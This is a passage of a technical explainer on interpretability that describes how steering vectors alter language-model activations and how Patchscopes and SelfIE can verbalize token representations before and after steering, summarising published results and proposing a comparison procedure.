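# Reading the Effects of Steering Vectors with Patchscopes and SelfIE

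## What are a token representation, a steering vector and a patch?

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal activations while it runs to change its behavior, for example to make it write more about some topic or refuse more requests. This doesn't change the model's weights. Patchscopes and SelfIE are two methods for putting internal activations into words. Both copy one vector from a running model into a separate prompt and let a model describe it. Researchers can use these methods to compare what a model represents at the same token before and after steering.

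The experiment rests on a few facts about transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

### One vector per token and layer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The split differs from model to model. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. Anyone who wants to inspect a word's vector may therefore have to choose among several. The model passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention carries information from earlier positions to later ones, never the reverse. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately.

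Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it to what is already there:

h(after layer) = h(before layer) + attention output + MLP output

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), expands this rule into one long sum. Apart from some rescaling steps, the vector after any layer equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Its value at one token position after a given layer is the token representation, or hidden state. The word "dogs" in "I love dogs" therefore has a separate representation after each layer. In another sentence, "dogs" would have different representations, because attention mixes in the words that came before.

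After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one direction for every token in the vocabulary. The more closely the vector lines up with a token's direction, the higher that token's score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The model picks a next token, appends it to the text and runs again. It makes a prediction at every position, so the final vector at "dogs" is used to predict the token after "dogs". A token's vector therefore carries information about more than that token, and by the last layer it must encode a prediction of the next one.

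### Making a steering vector

The simplest way to make a steering vector uses two prompts. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) run a model on "Love" and on "Hate", record the activations at the same layer in both runs, and subtract the second from the first. Much of what the two prompts have in common cancels, leaving a vector that ideally points from hate towards love. When they added the activations for "Love" alone to those for the prompt "I hate you because", GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, went on insulting the reader, but when they added "Love" minus "Hate", it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

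A single pair also carries accidents of its own wording. The usual remedy is to average over many examples:

v = (mean of h over positive examples) − (mean of h over negative examples)

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for steering methods, builds such vectors from 144 texts per concept, half of which express the concept. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) uses matched pairs instead. Each pair contains the same multiple-choice question, once with the answer that shows the target behaviour and once with the opposite answer. The paper averages the differences within pairs, which gives the same vector as the formula above when every positive example has a negative partner.

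Im and Li also prove that if the same vector is added to every negative representation, the mean of the differences minimises the average squared distance to the positive partners. This holds for the same reason that the mean of a set of numbers is the single value with the smallest average squared distance to them. In their tests on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, the mean also beat the alternatives on most behaviours. On questions about refusal, steering with it gave the target answer 90% of the time, against 80% for a vector taken from a trained classifier and 64% for one taken from the main axis of variation among the differences. But the theorem only covers distances between vectors, so it guarantees nothing about any single example or about what later layers do with the shifted vector. The approach is also limited as a means of control, since Wu and colleagues found that plain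 prompting steered two Gemma models better than any method that edits representations.

### Adding it: weddings in GPT-2-XL

To steer, one adds the vector to the residual stream at a chosen layer and lets the run continue:

h' = h + αv

The steering strength α scales the steering vector, and a negative α reverses its direction. Turner and colleagues explain the operation with a "wedding" vector and the prompt "I love dogs". A vector in GPT-2-XL has 1,600 entries, but their example simplifies it to one and uses invented numbers to illustrate the real procedure. They run the model on "wedding", record the residual stream just before layer 6, leave the contrasting prompt empty, and add the recorded values to the first positions of the run on "I love dogs".

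| Position | Value before layer 6 | Added (α = 1) | Steered value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker that opens the text | −10 | −10 | −20 |
| "I" | 20 | 36 | 56 |
| "love" | 35 | nothing | 35 |
| "dogs" | 5 | nothing | 5 |

With α = 2, the value at "I" would become 92. If the example had subtracted a second prompt's vectors, the value at the opening marker would not have changed, because no text precedes the marker and so both prompts produce the same vector there.

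In the last row, the intervention does not directly change "dogs". The token's representation changes only from layer 6 onwards, as attention brings in information from the altered positions. A vector taken from "dogs" after that point is still a steered state, meaning a token representation from a run in which steering was active. Other methods add the steering vector to tokens directly, and Im and Li describe the common practice of adding v at every token the model generates.

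Adding the wedding vector makes the model write about weddings. Turner and colleagues added it at different layers and counted the completions that contained wedding-related words. At the best layer, more than 90% did, compared with about 2% without steering. These counts are stronger evidence than the sample texts, because the showcase examples were the best of three attempts. Steering too strongly can damage the text. When they added a vector made from "I talk about weddings constantly" and its negation at layer 20 with α = 100, the model still mentioned weddings but no longer wrote grammatically.

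Two tests by Turner and colleagues suggest that adding a steering vector is not equivalent to adding a word to the prompt, at least for these vectors in this model. The first test used the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector, which makes completions angrier when added at layer 20. They replaced it with the difference between the two words' starting vectors, before any layer had processed them. The anger almost disappeared, so most of the effect came from what the early layers had computed. The second test compared the wedding vector with the word "weddings" placed in front of each sentence. Both improved the model's predictions of sentences about weddings by about the same amount. On unrelated sentences, the extra word raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, by 13%, while the vector left it almost unchanged. The tests do not show what the vector changes instead.

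### A patch replaces where steering adds

Activation patching is the second basic operation on internal vectors. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it as overwriting activations in one run with activations saved from another. Their example goes as follows:

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite a chosen activation with the saved one.
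3. Compare the scores for "Paris" and "Rome" with those of the unpatched run.
4. Repeat for other layers and components.

If the answer moves towards "Paris", the copied activation was sufficient, in that context, to carry over the Louvre's answer. Copying in the reverse direction, from a run that lacks the behaviour into one that has it, tests whether the activation was necessary. The two tests can give different results, for instance when a second component can do the same job. A patch in either direction traces only what differs between the prompts. The Louvre and Colosseum prompts differ in their landmark, so patching between them finds where the model processes landmarks. Heimersheim and Nanda would patch from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" to find where the model represents the prompt's language.

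Steering adds a vector v, scaled by an adjustable strength α, to the original representation h, whereas a full patch replaces h with a vector from another run. A patched vector normally comes from a text the model has processed, but h + αv may be a vector that no text would produce, especially when α is large. Patchscopes and SelfIE patch a vector into a prompt worded to elicit a description of it. When that vector comes from a steered run, the model may have to describe a vector unlike any it has processed.

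### The logit lens

There is a cheaper way to read a vector. The unembedding matrix normally acts on the last layer's output, but nothing prevents anyone from applying it earlier. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced this trick in 2020 under the name logit lens:

logit lens(h) = unembedding applied to the rescaled h

The result is a ranking of vocabulary tokens for any layer and position. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the formula gives the output the model would produce if all the remaining layers added nothing. This works reasonably well for GPT-2, where the rankings settle fairly steadily on the final answer.

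In a small example, Lincroft and colleagues use both the lens and a patch on one vector. They run the model on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and apply the lens at layer 20 to the token "Tower", where it ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. When they copy that vector into a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model's answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris". The lens's top word, "France", was a sensible hint about the vector's content but not the word the model produced.

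In early layers the lens often fails. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top-ranked token was often just the input token. The lens is also systematically biased towards certain words. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average word distribution differed from that of the final output by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final outputs of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by less than 0.01 bits. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports a related pattern, in which very common tokens dominate the early rankings and rarer, more fitting ones replace them in deeper layers.

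The cause is that the unembedding matrix fits the last layer's vectors, but the way a model encodes information changes from layer to layer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an early vector may store things like word position in directions that don't affect the matrix's output. Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens learns a correction for each layer that translates its vectors into the final layer's format before unembedding them. Its predictions are much closer to the model's real output. However, it still outputs only single tokens, and it is trained to match the model's own final prediction of the next token. A ranking of words that might follow "dogs" is not enough to tell whether the representation of "dogs" has become associated with weddings. Barez and colleagues also caution that no readout of this kind shows that the model uses the information the readout finds.

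### What steered text leaves open

A steering vector can change the output in two ways because the residual stream is additive. First, the added αv stays in the running sum, so part of it can reach the unembedding matrix directly and raise the scores of words it aligns with. This can happen without any change in how the model represents the text. Second, every later layer takes the shifted vector as input and may compute something different from it.

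Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) give a clear example of the first case in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*. They trained steering vectors to improve mathematical reasoning, one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vector for the last layer mostly made the answer more likely to start with the word "To". Appending "To" to the prompt without steering recovered about three quarters of the gain in accuracy, so the apparent improvement in reasoning came largely from a better first word. Vectors trained at earlier layers shifted the final hidden states in a markedly different way, so the finding does not carry over to them. It may not hold for vectors made from contrasting prompts either.

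For those, *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) has a more direct test. It steers models from one software tool to another with mean differences, and compares these with the output direction of the target tool's name alone. The name's direction works better near the end of the network, but the mean difference works better in the layers where the representations of different tools separate. Merely pushing towards the name would not explain the mean difference's advantage there. Even so, a vector that does more than promote a word need not change what any particular token represents. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, write that the field still lacks an interpretable account of how steering works.

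Suppose a steered GPT-2-XL continues "I love dogs" with a sentence about a bride. The same sentence could arise in two ways. Steering may have added information about weddings to the vector at "dogs", which later layers then use. Or that vector may still represent the same information as before, and steering may only have raised the scores of words like "bride" at the output.

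## How do Patchscopes and SelfIE put a hidden vector into words?

The logit lens's ranking of next words isn't enough to choose between those two explanations of the bride sentence. Patchscopes and SelfIE, which two research groups developed at about the same time in 2024, turn a vector into phrases and sentences. Both rely on language models being good at repeating, continuing and summarising text.

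### The parts of a Patchscope

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, break every reading down into a source and a target. The source identifies the vector under study and has four parts:

- a prompt S
- a token position i in that prompt
- a model M, which processes the prompt
- a layer ℓ, whose output at position i is the vector

The run of M on S is the source run. The target determines where the vector goes and has five parts:

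- a target prompt T, worded to draw out a description
- a position i* in it, where a placeholder such as "x" or "?" stands
- a mapping f, which may transform the vector on the way
- a model M*, the interpreter, which runs the target prompt
- a layer ℓ* of the interpreter, where the vector goes in

The patch itself is a single replacement:

h̄(i*, ℓ*) ← f(h(i, ℓ))

Here h is the token representation from the source run, and h̄ is the placeholder's representation in the target run. The interpreter's remaining layers process the inserted vector like any other, and the interpreter then continues the prompt. Its output, either text or token probabilities, is the reading.

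When a model reads its own vectors, f usually leaves them unchanged. Two different models don't store information in the same format, so when one reads the other's vectors, Ghandeharioun and colleagues fit f as an affine mapping, which multiplies the vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector. In the Vicuna family of chat models, when the 13-billion-parameter version read vectors from the 7-billion-parameter version, its descriptions of people and places were generally closer to Wikipedia's than the smaller model's own. Reading across models helped less with two Pythia models, where the smaller one already gave better descriptions than the larger one.

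The definition also covers older tools. The logit lens is the special case in which f changes nothing and ℓ* is the last layer. No layers are left to process the inserted vector, so the wording of the target prompt makes no difference. The tuned lens differs only in using a trained correction as f. The new idea is to insert the vector at an earlier layer, into a prompt that elicits a particular kind of description.

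### Repeating a word, describing a name

The simplest target prompt is a pattern of repeated words, which the paper calls the token identity prompt:

tok₁ → tok₁; tok₂ → tok₂; ...; tokₖ

Caciularu and Ghandeharioun (2024), in a blog post also titled *Patchscopes*, give an example. The source prompt is "Patchscopes is robust. It helps interpret…", and the vector under study is the one at "It". The reading takes four steps:

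1. Run the model on the source prompt and save the vector at "It" after layer 4.
2. Start a second run on "cat->cat; 135->135; hello->hello; ?".
3. Overwrite the representation of "?" with the saved vector.
4. Let the run continue and look at the next word.

The natural way to continue this pattern is to repeat whatever is at the "?" position. In the example, the model writes "Patchscopes". That word isn't in the target prompt, and the model is very unlikely to have produced such an unusual name by chance. The information must have come from the vector, so the representation of "It" already included what the pronoun refers to by layer 4.

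The words in the pattern are arbitrary. Ghandeharioun and colleagues drew between one and ten of them at random, and five different random sets gave similar results with Llama 2 13B. But the readings were less accurate overall when the examples were replaced with padding before the placeholder.

A second prompt is a list of short descriptions. It begins "Syria: Country in the Middle East, Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor", adds a similar entry for Samsung, and ends with the placeholder "x", so a model that continues the list has to describe whatever is at "x". The researchers used this prompt to study how a model combines the tokens of a name. They ran Pythia 12B on "Alexander the Great", took the vector at the last token after each early layer, and inserted it at "x" in the same layer of the target run.

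| Layer | What the model wrote after the inserted vector | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Britain: Country in the European Union" | Great Britain |
| 2 | "Wall Street Crash of 1929", described as an American financial crisis | the Great Depression |
| 3 | "Wall Street Bubble: The Great Depression" | the Great Depression |
| 4 | "Wall Street: Wall Street in New York City" | Wall Street |
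| 5 | "Ancient Greek ruler", with a further phrase about his conquests | Alexander the Great |

The last column is the researchers' own judgement. After layer 1, the vector holds little more than the word "Great", and the model completes it into a familiar phrase. By layer 5, attention has brought in enough from the two earlier words to identify the king. The first row shows why such readings need care. The vector is probably compatible with many names and the interpreter fills in a common one, so we shouldn't conclude that Pythia first represents Alexander as a country.

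Other names show the same progression. With "Diana, Princess of Wales", Vicuna 13B describes a country at layers 1 to 3, a royal title at layers 4 and 5, and Diana herself at layer 6. To test this on more than chosen examples, Ghandeharioun and colleagues took the 200 most popular and 200 least popular subjects from PopQA, a set of factual questions, and measured the word overlap between the readings and Wikipedia's short descriptions. The overlap rose over the first five layers and then slowly fell. It was much lower for the least popular subjects.

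The fall after layer 5 probably comes more from the tool than from the vectors. With "Paris Hilton", the readings from Vicuna 13B go from a type of pasta to a hotel chain to "Socialite and television personality" at layers 5 and 6. From layer 7 onwards they describe the letter x instead, and at layer 10 the model writes "x is a placeholder". The researchers call this placeholder contamination. A vector inserted at layer 7 replaces x only from that layer on, so the first six layers still process an ordinary x. When the interpreter generates several words, each new word can attend to those early representations.

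Inserting the vector at an earlier layer leaves less of the placeholder behind. In their interactive article *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?*, Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024) put every vector into the first layer of a 40-layer model and found that names typically came out right somewhere before source layer 20. As rules of thumb, they recommend matching the source and target layers as a starting point, choosing an earlier target layer for longer descriptions, and placing the placeholder late in the prompt. They write that no general guidelines exist yet.

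### SelfIE: a request for a summary

Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, start from the observation that a chat model can summarise a message when a user asks it to. They replace the message with a vector. Their main experiments use Llama-2-70B-Chat, a chat model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, and go as follows:

1. Run the model on a source text and save the vector at the token and layer of interest.
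2. Write a target prompt in which the user's message is just the placeholder "[X]", repeated five times, and the model's reply already begins "Sure, I'll summarize your message:".
3. Run this prompt, and at layer 3 replace the representations of all five placeholders with copies of the saved vector.
4. Generate the next token, add it to the text, and make the same replacement again in the next pass, until the description is complete.

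Because the start of the reply is already written, the model will most likely continue it with a summary. Without that start, a chat model might reply with a question about what "[X]" means. Step 4 repeats the replacement to keep the vector in place. If the researchers patched only once and the model then recomputed the whole prompt for the next token, it would use the ordinary "[X]" from the second token on.

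A vector inserted at layer 3 may come from a layer as late as 60. Chen and colleagues suppose that this works because every layer adds to the same residual stream, which would give all layers a roughly common format. Their explanation can only be approximately right, because the format does change from layer to layer, which is why the tuned lens exists. In their tests, inserting below layer 20 generally gave the most accurate readings. Accuracy fell for later insertion, perhaps because too few layers remained to carry the information from the placeholder to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) also found that the first few layers work about equally well, and inserted its vectors before the first layer. It tried five scalings of each vector, because SelfIE is sensitive to the vector's length.

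One example in the paper follows a physics question about syrup through the layers. Readings from early layers mention that the syrup is glittery, those from later layers mention that it is thick, and those from still later layers contain the term "viscosity". This is a plausible order for working out an answer, but the researchers selected the example, and a fluent model can also produce a plausible order without drawing on the vectors. To mark which words depend on the vector, the researchers compute a relevancy score, which compares each word's probability with and without the patch.

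### What the methods share

Both methods read one vector at a time, need no training when a model reads itself, and produce free text. Their usual set-ups differ in the details:

| | Patchscopes | SelfIE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreter | the same model or another | the same model |
| Target prompt | a pattern or an unfinished phrase | a request for a summary, or a question |
| Placeholders | one | five, all with the same vector |
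| Layer of insertion | varies, often the same as the source layer | layer 3 |
| Mapping | none, or affine | none |

SelfIE is nearly a special case of Patchscopes. The main formal difference is that a Patchscope, as defined, replaces one position in the target prompt, while SelfIE replaces five. The difference in prompts matters more in practice. A Patchscopes prompt built from a pattern of repeated words or a list of descriptions works even with models trained only to continue text, such as Pythia. SelfIE's prompts need a model that follows instructions, and one of SelfIE's own tests includes a case where the model doesn't follow them.

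### Recovering the next word

Neither Patchscopes nor SelfIE tests its method on steered states. Both take their test vectors from ordinary runs, so the results indicate how well the methods work on normal token representations.

The first Patchscopes test measures how early a model's next word can be read from its vectors. Ghandeharioun and colleagues took 2,000 text samples from the Pile, a large collection of training text, and four models with between 6 and 13 billion parameters. For each layer they compared the token identity prompt with the logit lens and the tuned lens, using two scores. Precision@1 is the share of samples in which the reading's top token is also the top token of the model's real output. Surprisal measures how bad a wrong guess is:

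surprisal = −log p(top token of the reading)

where p is the probability the model's real output gives to that token. With logarithms to base 2, a guess to which the model itself gives a probability of one half scores 1 bit, and a guess with a probability of 1% scores 6.6 bits. Lower is better.

From layer 10 upwards, the token identity prompt beat both the logit lens and the tuned lens in all four models, with gains of up to 98% in layers 18 to 22. All the methods did badly in the first ten layers, where the prompt did about as well as the logit lens and slightly worse than the tuned lens. Since the target prompt contains nothing from the source text, the result means that a single vector from the middle of the network often carries enough information to predict the next word without its context.

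The comparison isn't quite even. As the researchers acknowledge, the patched vector still passes through the interpreter's remaining layers, whereas the lenses jump straight to the output. Their tuned lens was also simpler than that of Belrose and colleagues. They fitted it to make the translated vectors resemble final-layer vectors, not to match the model's predictions. The test also scores a reading on whether it names the next word. For the vector at "dogs", success would mean recovering the likely next word after "I love dogs", which would reveal little about what the model represents about the dogs themselves.

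### Extracting facts

The second test checks whether a reading can recover facts about the thing a token refers to. The researchers took sentences that mention something such as the United States, copied the vector at "States", and inserted it at the "x" in an unfinished phrase such as "The largest city in x". The reading counted as correct if "New York City" appeared within the next 20 tokens. They ran the test on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, with 1,453 examples covering twelve kinds of facts. They used only facts that GPT-J could also complete in ordinary text.

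The comparison method was a probe, a simple classifier trained to pick the right answer from the vector. Averaged over source layers, the Patchscope was significantly more accurate in six of the twelve tasks and significantly less accurate in one. A selection of the results:

| Task | Probe | Patchscope |
|---|---|---|
| Company's chief executive | 5.0% | 47.8% |
| Country's currency | 17.7% | 51.0% |
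| Colour of a fruit's outside | 35.5% | 71.0% |
| Substance's phase (solid, liquid or gas) | 73.8% | 91.9% |
| Star's constellation | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| Object's broader category | 65.6% | 54.8% |

When the Patchscope did worse than the probe, it was almost always in the later layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues explain that vectors in those layers shift towards predicting the next word, which makes a fact about the current word harder to extract. The vector may still contain the fact, since a probe can sometimes recover it.

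Two features of the design favour the Patchscope. Half of the tasks had fewer than 40 examples, which is very little for training a probe. More importantly, the researchers inserted each vector at every layer of the target run and counted the reading as correct if any of the texts contained the answer, while the probe made only one prediction. Someone reading an unknown vector can't use this rule, because they don't know the answer and so can't tell which text is right.

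In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) repeated six of the tasks with two newer 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Ministral. Under the same generous rule, Patchscopes averaged 38% with Llama and 27% with Ministral. The researchers also tried a single setting, inserting a vector from layer 15 into the first layer of the target run. With Llama, accuracy fell from 73% to roughly 20% for the sport an athlete plays, and from 31% to about 10% for a country's currency. The higher figures are averages over source layers 1 to 15, so the choice of source layer may account for some of the drop, but many attempts per vector clearly help.

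The same study includes a baseline with no vector, in which the model receives the source text and the unfinished phrase as ordinary text. Llama answers correctly 64% of the time and Ministral 68%. So a correct answer on these tasks isn't good evidence that the method found something hidden. A model that can work out from the vector that the text is about the United States can supply the rest from general knowledge.

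### What the layers after the patch may add

Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that the layers after the patch are a working part of a language model and can add information to the vector they receive. Suppose the vector at "States" goes into "The official currency of x" and the model writes "dollar". The vector may already have contained the currency, or it may only have identified the country, with the later layers retrieving the currency from the model's weights as they would for the written words "United States". The output doesn't show which happened. Their description of the method allows for both cases, since they write that it reveals whether information "can be decoded from the patched representation via the post-patching computation".

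The target prompt contains none of the source text, so the patched vector is the interpreter's only source of information about that text. If the prompt stays the same and the interpreter outputs "dollar" for a vector from one text and "yen" for a vector from another, the difference must come from the vectors. Each vector must contain enough information to lead the later layers to its answer, even if it doesn't contain the answer itself.

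The paper's last experiment uses this extra computation to help a model answer two-step questions, such as "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script". A model may be able to name Microsoft as the language's creator and to name Microsoft's CEO, yet fail to combine the two steps. The researchers process the phrase about the company separately, take the vector at its last token, which is likely to represent Microsoft, and insert it at the end of "The current CEO of". The layers after the patch then only have to find the CEO.

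They generated 1,104 such questions and kept the 46 for which Vicuna 13B could answer each step separately. The model answered 19.57% of these correctly without help, 35.71% with the chain-of-thought prompt "Let's think step by step", and 50% (23 questions) with the patch.

That is weak evidence that patching beats written reasoning. A question counted as solved if any combination of source and target layer gave the right answer. Vicuna 13B has 40 layers, so patching had up to 1,600 attempts per question, while each baseline had one. The chain-of-thought baseline had only 20 tokens for both its reasoning and its answer. The questions also had little variety, since 33 of the 46 began with a food's country of origin. (No whole number of questions out of 46 gives 35.71%, so that figure may come from a slightly different set.) The researchers present the result as a proof of concept and note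 that they used their knowledge of each question's structure to decide where to patch.

In this experiment, the later layers are supposed to turn a vector for Microsoft into the name of its chief executive, and in some cases they do. They could also turn a faint trace of "wedding" in the vector at "dogs" into a sentence about a bride. That sentence would be evidence that the vector contains a trace of "wedding", but not that it represents a bride.

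### Open or closed: SelfIE in TextWorld

General knowledge is less of a problem when the answer depends on what has just happened in a story. Chen and colleagues tested SelfIE on such stories using TextWorld, a program that generates text adventure games. In one sample, the player is in a bedroom with a closed wooden door and opens an antique trunk. The source prompt describes these events and ends with the words "wooden door". They take a vector from that last mention and insert it into a target prompt, where the model must describe the door's current state as either "open" or "closed".

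The target prompt mentions the door but leaves out the story, so information about the door's state has to come from the vector. The researchers removed accidental cues from the data, so a probe given only the object, or only the story without the object, could do no better than guess. They also randomised the order of the two options so that a preference for the first couldn't raise the score.

On 3,400 samples, SelfIE chose the right state 60 to 80% of the time, with better results for vectors from later layers. This is about as good as a linear probe trained on 100 labelled examples, and SelfIE needed none. Random guessing between two options is right about half the time, so 80% is a substantial improvement but 60% is only ten points better than chance. The paper overstates the result when it describes it as recovering 60 to 80% of the information about the object's state. If both kinds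 of error are equally common, a two-way answer that is right 80% of the time conveys about 0.28 bits out of a possible 1, and one that is right 60% of the time conveys about 0.03.

Smaller models did worse, apparently because they more often failed to follow the instruction to choose between the two options. The 7-billion-parameter version of the chat model failed to do so in 27% of cases, the 13-billion version in 18%, and the largest in 4%. When Chen and colleagues left those replies out, all three models reached similar accuracy. A reading can therefore fail because the interpreter doesn't follow the prompt, even when the vector contains the information.

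### Both methods on the same texts

The original tests use different models, prompts and scoring rules, so they can't show which method reads vectors better. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) ran both methods on the same 1,560 short texts, including encyclopedia entries, news and users' messages to chatbots. They took the vector at the last token of each text and had each method use it to answer one question about the text's overall meaning and one about a detail. Another language model graded the answers against the text from 0 to 1.

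With Llama 3.1 8B, Patchscopes scored 0.027 and SelfIE 0.120, each at its best source layer. With a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, they scored 0.017 and 0.044. Methods that train the same Llama model to interpret its own vectors scored 0.42 or higher. The two untrained methods answered about 98% of the questions or more, so nearly all of their failures were wrong or vague answers that a reader without the source text might have believed.

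In these runs, both methods inserted the vector at the same layer. The main difference was that SelfIE used five placeholders and Patchscopes used one. More copies of the vector may therefore help, although Zhao and colleagues didn't test this separately. They note that they asked each question directly instead of using the original Patchscopes prompt with its worked examples, so their scores don't contradict the readings of "Alexander the Great", which used such examples. Their task was also much harder, because one vector had to convey the content of up to 64 tokens of text, while the vector at the end of a name only has to identify one person.

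## How is the same token read before and after steering?

To see what steering does to a token, researchers can read it twice, once from a run with steering and once from a run without, keeping everything else the same. No published study appears to have done this with Patchscopes or SelfIE. The procedure below applies the definition of a Patchscope to the paired runs that researchers already use to study steering in other ways.

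Suppose a 40-layer chat model processes the sentence "Everyone was talking about the party". The steering vector v is a wedding vector, computed as the mean activations on texts about weddings minus the mean activations on other texts.

1. Run the model on the sentence without steering and save the vector at "party" after layer 20. This is the unsteered state, h.
2. Run it on the same sentence again, this time adding αv to every token's vector after layer 10. Save the vector at "party" after layer 20. This is the steered state, hₛ.
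3. Switch the steering off.
4. Patch h into the placeholder of the target prompt "x is a kind of" at layer 3, and let the interpreter continue the text.
5. Repeat step 4 with hₛ.

Suppose, in another invented example, that the interpreter generates "social gathering with food and music" for h and "reception held after a wedding" for hₛ. As with "dollar" and "yen" earlier, the difference must come from the vectors, unless the interpreter samples its words randomly, which can produce different readings of the same vector.

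Step 3 is easy to forget. The source model and the interpreter are usually the same model, so any steering code still running in step 4 also steers the interpreter.

Both runs also need the same text. A steered model that writes freely soon produces different words, leaving no common token to compare. Cheng and colleagues avoid this by feeding a finished response back into the model word by word, once with steering and once without. Comparing the early layers can catch other mistakes, because steering after layer 10 can't change anything before that point. Zhao (2026), in *Depth-Aware Activation Steering via Attention Residuals*, added a vector at layer 12 of a small Qwen model and found the attention patterns in layers 3, 7 and 11 exactly unchanged. If the two readings of "party" differ at layer 5 of the invented model, the code has an error.

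### Three vectors to patch

Besides the steered state, one might patch the steering vector itself or the propagated difference, which is the steered state minus the unsteered state at a layer after the addition.

| Patched vector | What its reading can answer |
|---|---|
| Steering vector, v | What does the interpreter make of this direction by itself? |
| Steered state, hₛ | What does "party" represent in the steered run? |
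| Propagated difference, hₛ − h | What has steering changed at "party" by this layer? |

A reading of v doesn't involve "party" and would be the same for every sentence. It can help us check that the vector is about weddings, but it doesn't help us find out what steering does to a particular word.

Of these vectors, only the steered state actually occurs in the model at "party" during a run. Its reading has to be compared with that of h, because the sentence might suggest a wedding even without steering. The propagated difference removes whatever the two runs share, so it can reveal a small change that the word's ordinary meaning would otherwise obscure. But the interpreter then has to describe a difference between two representations, a kind of vector it doesn't normally process.

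The interpreter may describe the difference between the steered and unsteered states as "wedding" but still describe the steered state as "social gathering". In that case, steering has added something about weddings, but not enough to change how the interpreter describes the party.

### What the addition guarantees

Because every layer adds its output to the residual stream, the steered state at layer 20 has a simple form:

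hₛ = h + αv + (changes in the outputs of layers 11 to 20)

The terms after h make up the propagated difference. Right after layer 10, no later layer has run, so the last term is zero and the steered state is h + αv. Patching this state shows how the interpreter decodes the sum, but not how the source model processes it, because the source model hasn't done so yet. One could produce the same vector without a steered run by adding αv to a saved h. A reading of "wedding reception" at this layer is therefore weak evidence that the model has reinterpreted the party.

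Zhao measured this. The steering vector came from the description of a concise persona, and the score was how closely the model's hidden state aligned with the output directions of three characters from that description. Zhao compared the measured increase in the score with the increase from adding the vector to the unsteered state. At the layer where the vector was added, the addition alone gave 123% of the measured increase, so the model's own processing had slightly counteracted the addition.

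Zhao attributes the whole increase, from five layers after the addition onwards, to the model's processing. That seems to overstate the model's contribution, because αv stays in the running sum unless later layers cancel it. In Zhao's data, the shift five layers after the addition still had a cosine similarity of 0.42 with the steering vector, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means orthogonal.

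There is a stricter comparison for later layers. If R is any numerical score of how much a reading is about weddings, the change in the score splits into two parts:

R(hₛ) − R(h) = [R(h + αv) − R(h)] + [R(hₛ) − R(h + αv)]

Both h and hₛ come from layer 20, and h + αv is computed by adding αv directly to h at that layer. The first bracket is the effect of the addition alone, and the second is the effect of layers 11 to 20. If h + αv and the actual steered state hₛ give the same reading, that reading provides no evidence that those layers did anything with the wedding vector.

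### How the shift changes in later layers

Sinii and colleagues measured propagated differences directly, using vectors they had trained for mathematical reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They steered at one layer and computed the difference at every later layer for many tokens. They then compared each token's difference with the average over all tokens and with the steering vector they had trained separately for that later layer.

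In the Qwen model, the differences still pointed in nearly the same direction one layer after the addition, where their cosine similarities to their average were at least 0.8. They spread out in later layers, though the similarity stayed above 0.3 and rose again towards the end. Their similarity to the later layers' own steering vectors dropped much faster, to almost zero. The Llama model showed a similar pattern. So the change that early steering produces at layer 20 differs from the vector one would train for layer 20, even if both improve the model's answers about equally.

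Two orthogonal vectors could still have the same effect, so Sinii and colleagues trained new vectors for layers 14 and 15 that had to be orthogonal to the original ones. Neither performed as well as the original, which suggests that steering at different layers works through different mechanisms.

In the invented example, a wedding vector made from layer-20 activations therefore can't substitute for the effect of steering at layer 10 on layer 20. One has to read the steered state or the propagated difference. Because of the spread between tokens, a reading at "party" also may not hold for "talking".

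Even so, the original direction can persist through later layers. Sinii and colleagues compared the shift with other layers' vectors, whereas Zhao compared it with the added vector and found that the similarity fell gradually from 0.62 at the layer of addition to 0.18 at the last layer. That is still a clear trace, because two random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.03 in size. The two studies used very different vectors and models, and neither used a vector made from contrasting texts, so a wedding vector may behave differently from both.

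### Two routes to a token

Steering can change "party" directly, by adding αv at its position, or indirectly, through attention to earlier steered words. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes both routes.

To separate the routes, one can replace the single steered run with three:

- **Direct only:** add αv at "party" and nowhere else. The earlier words stay as they were.
- **Attention only:** add αv at every word before "party", but not at "party" itself.
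- **Both:** add αv everywhere.

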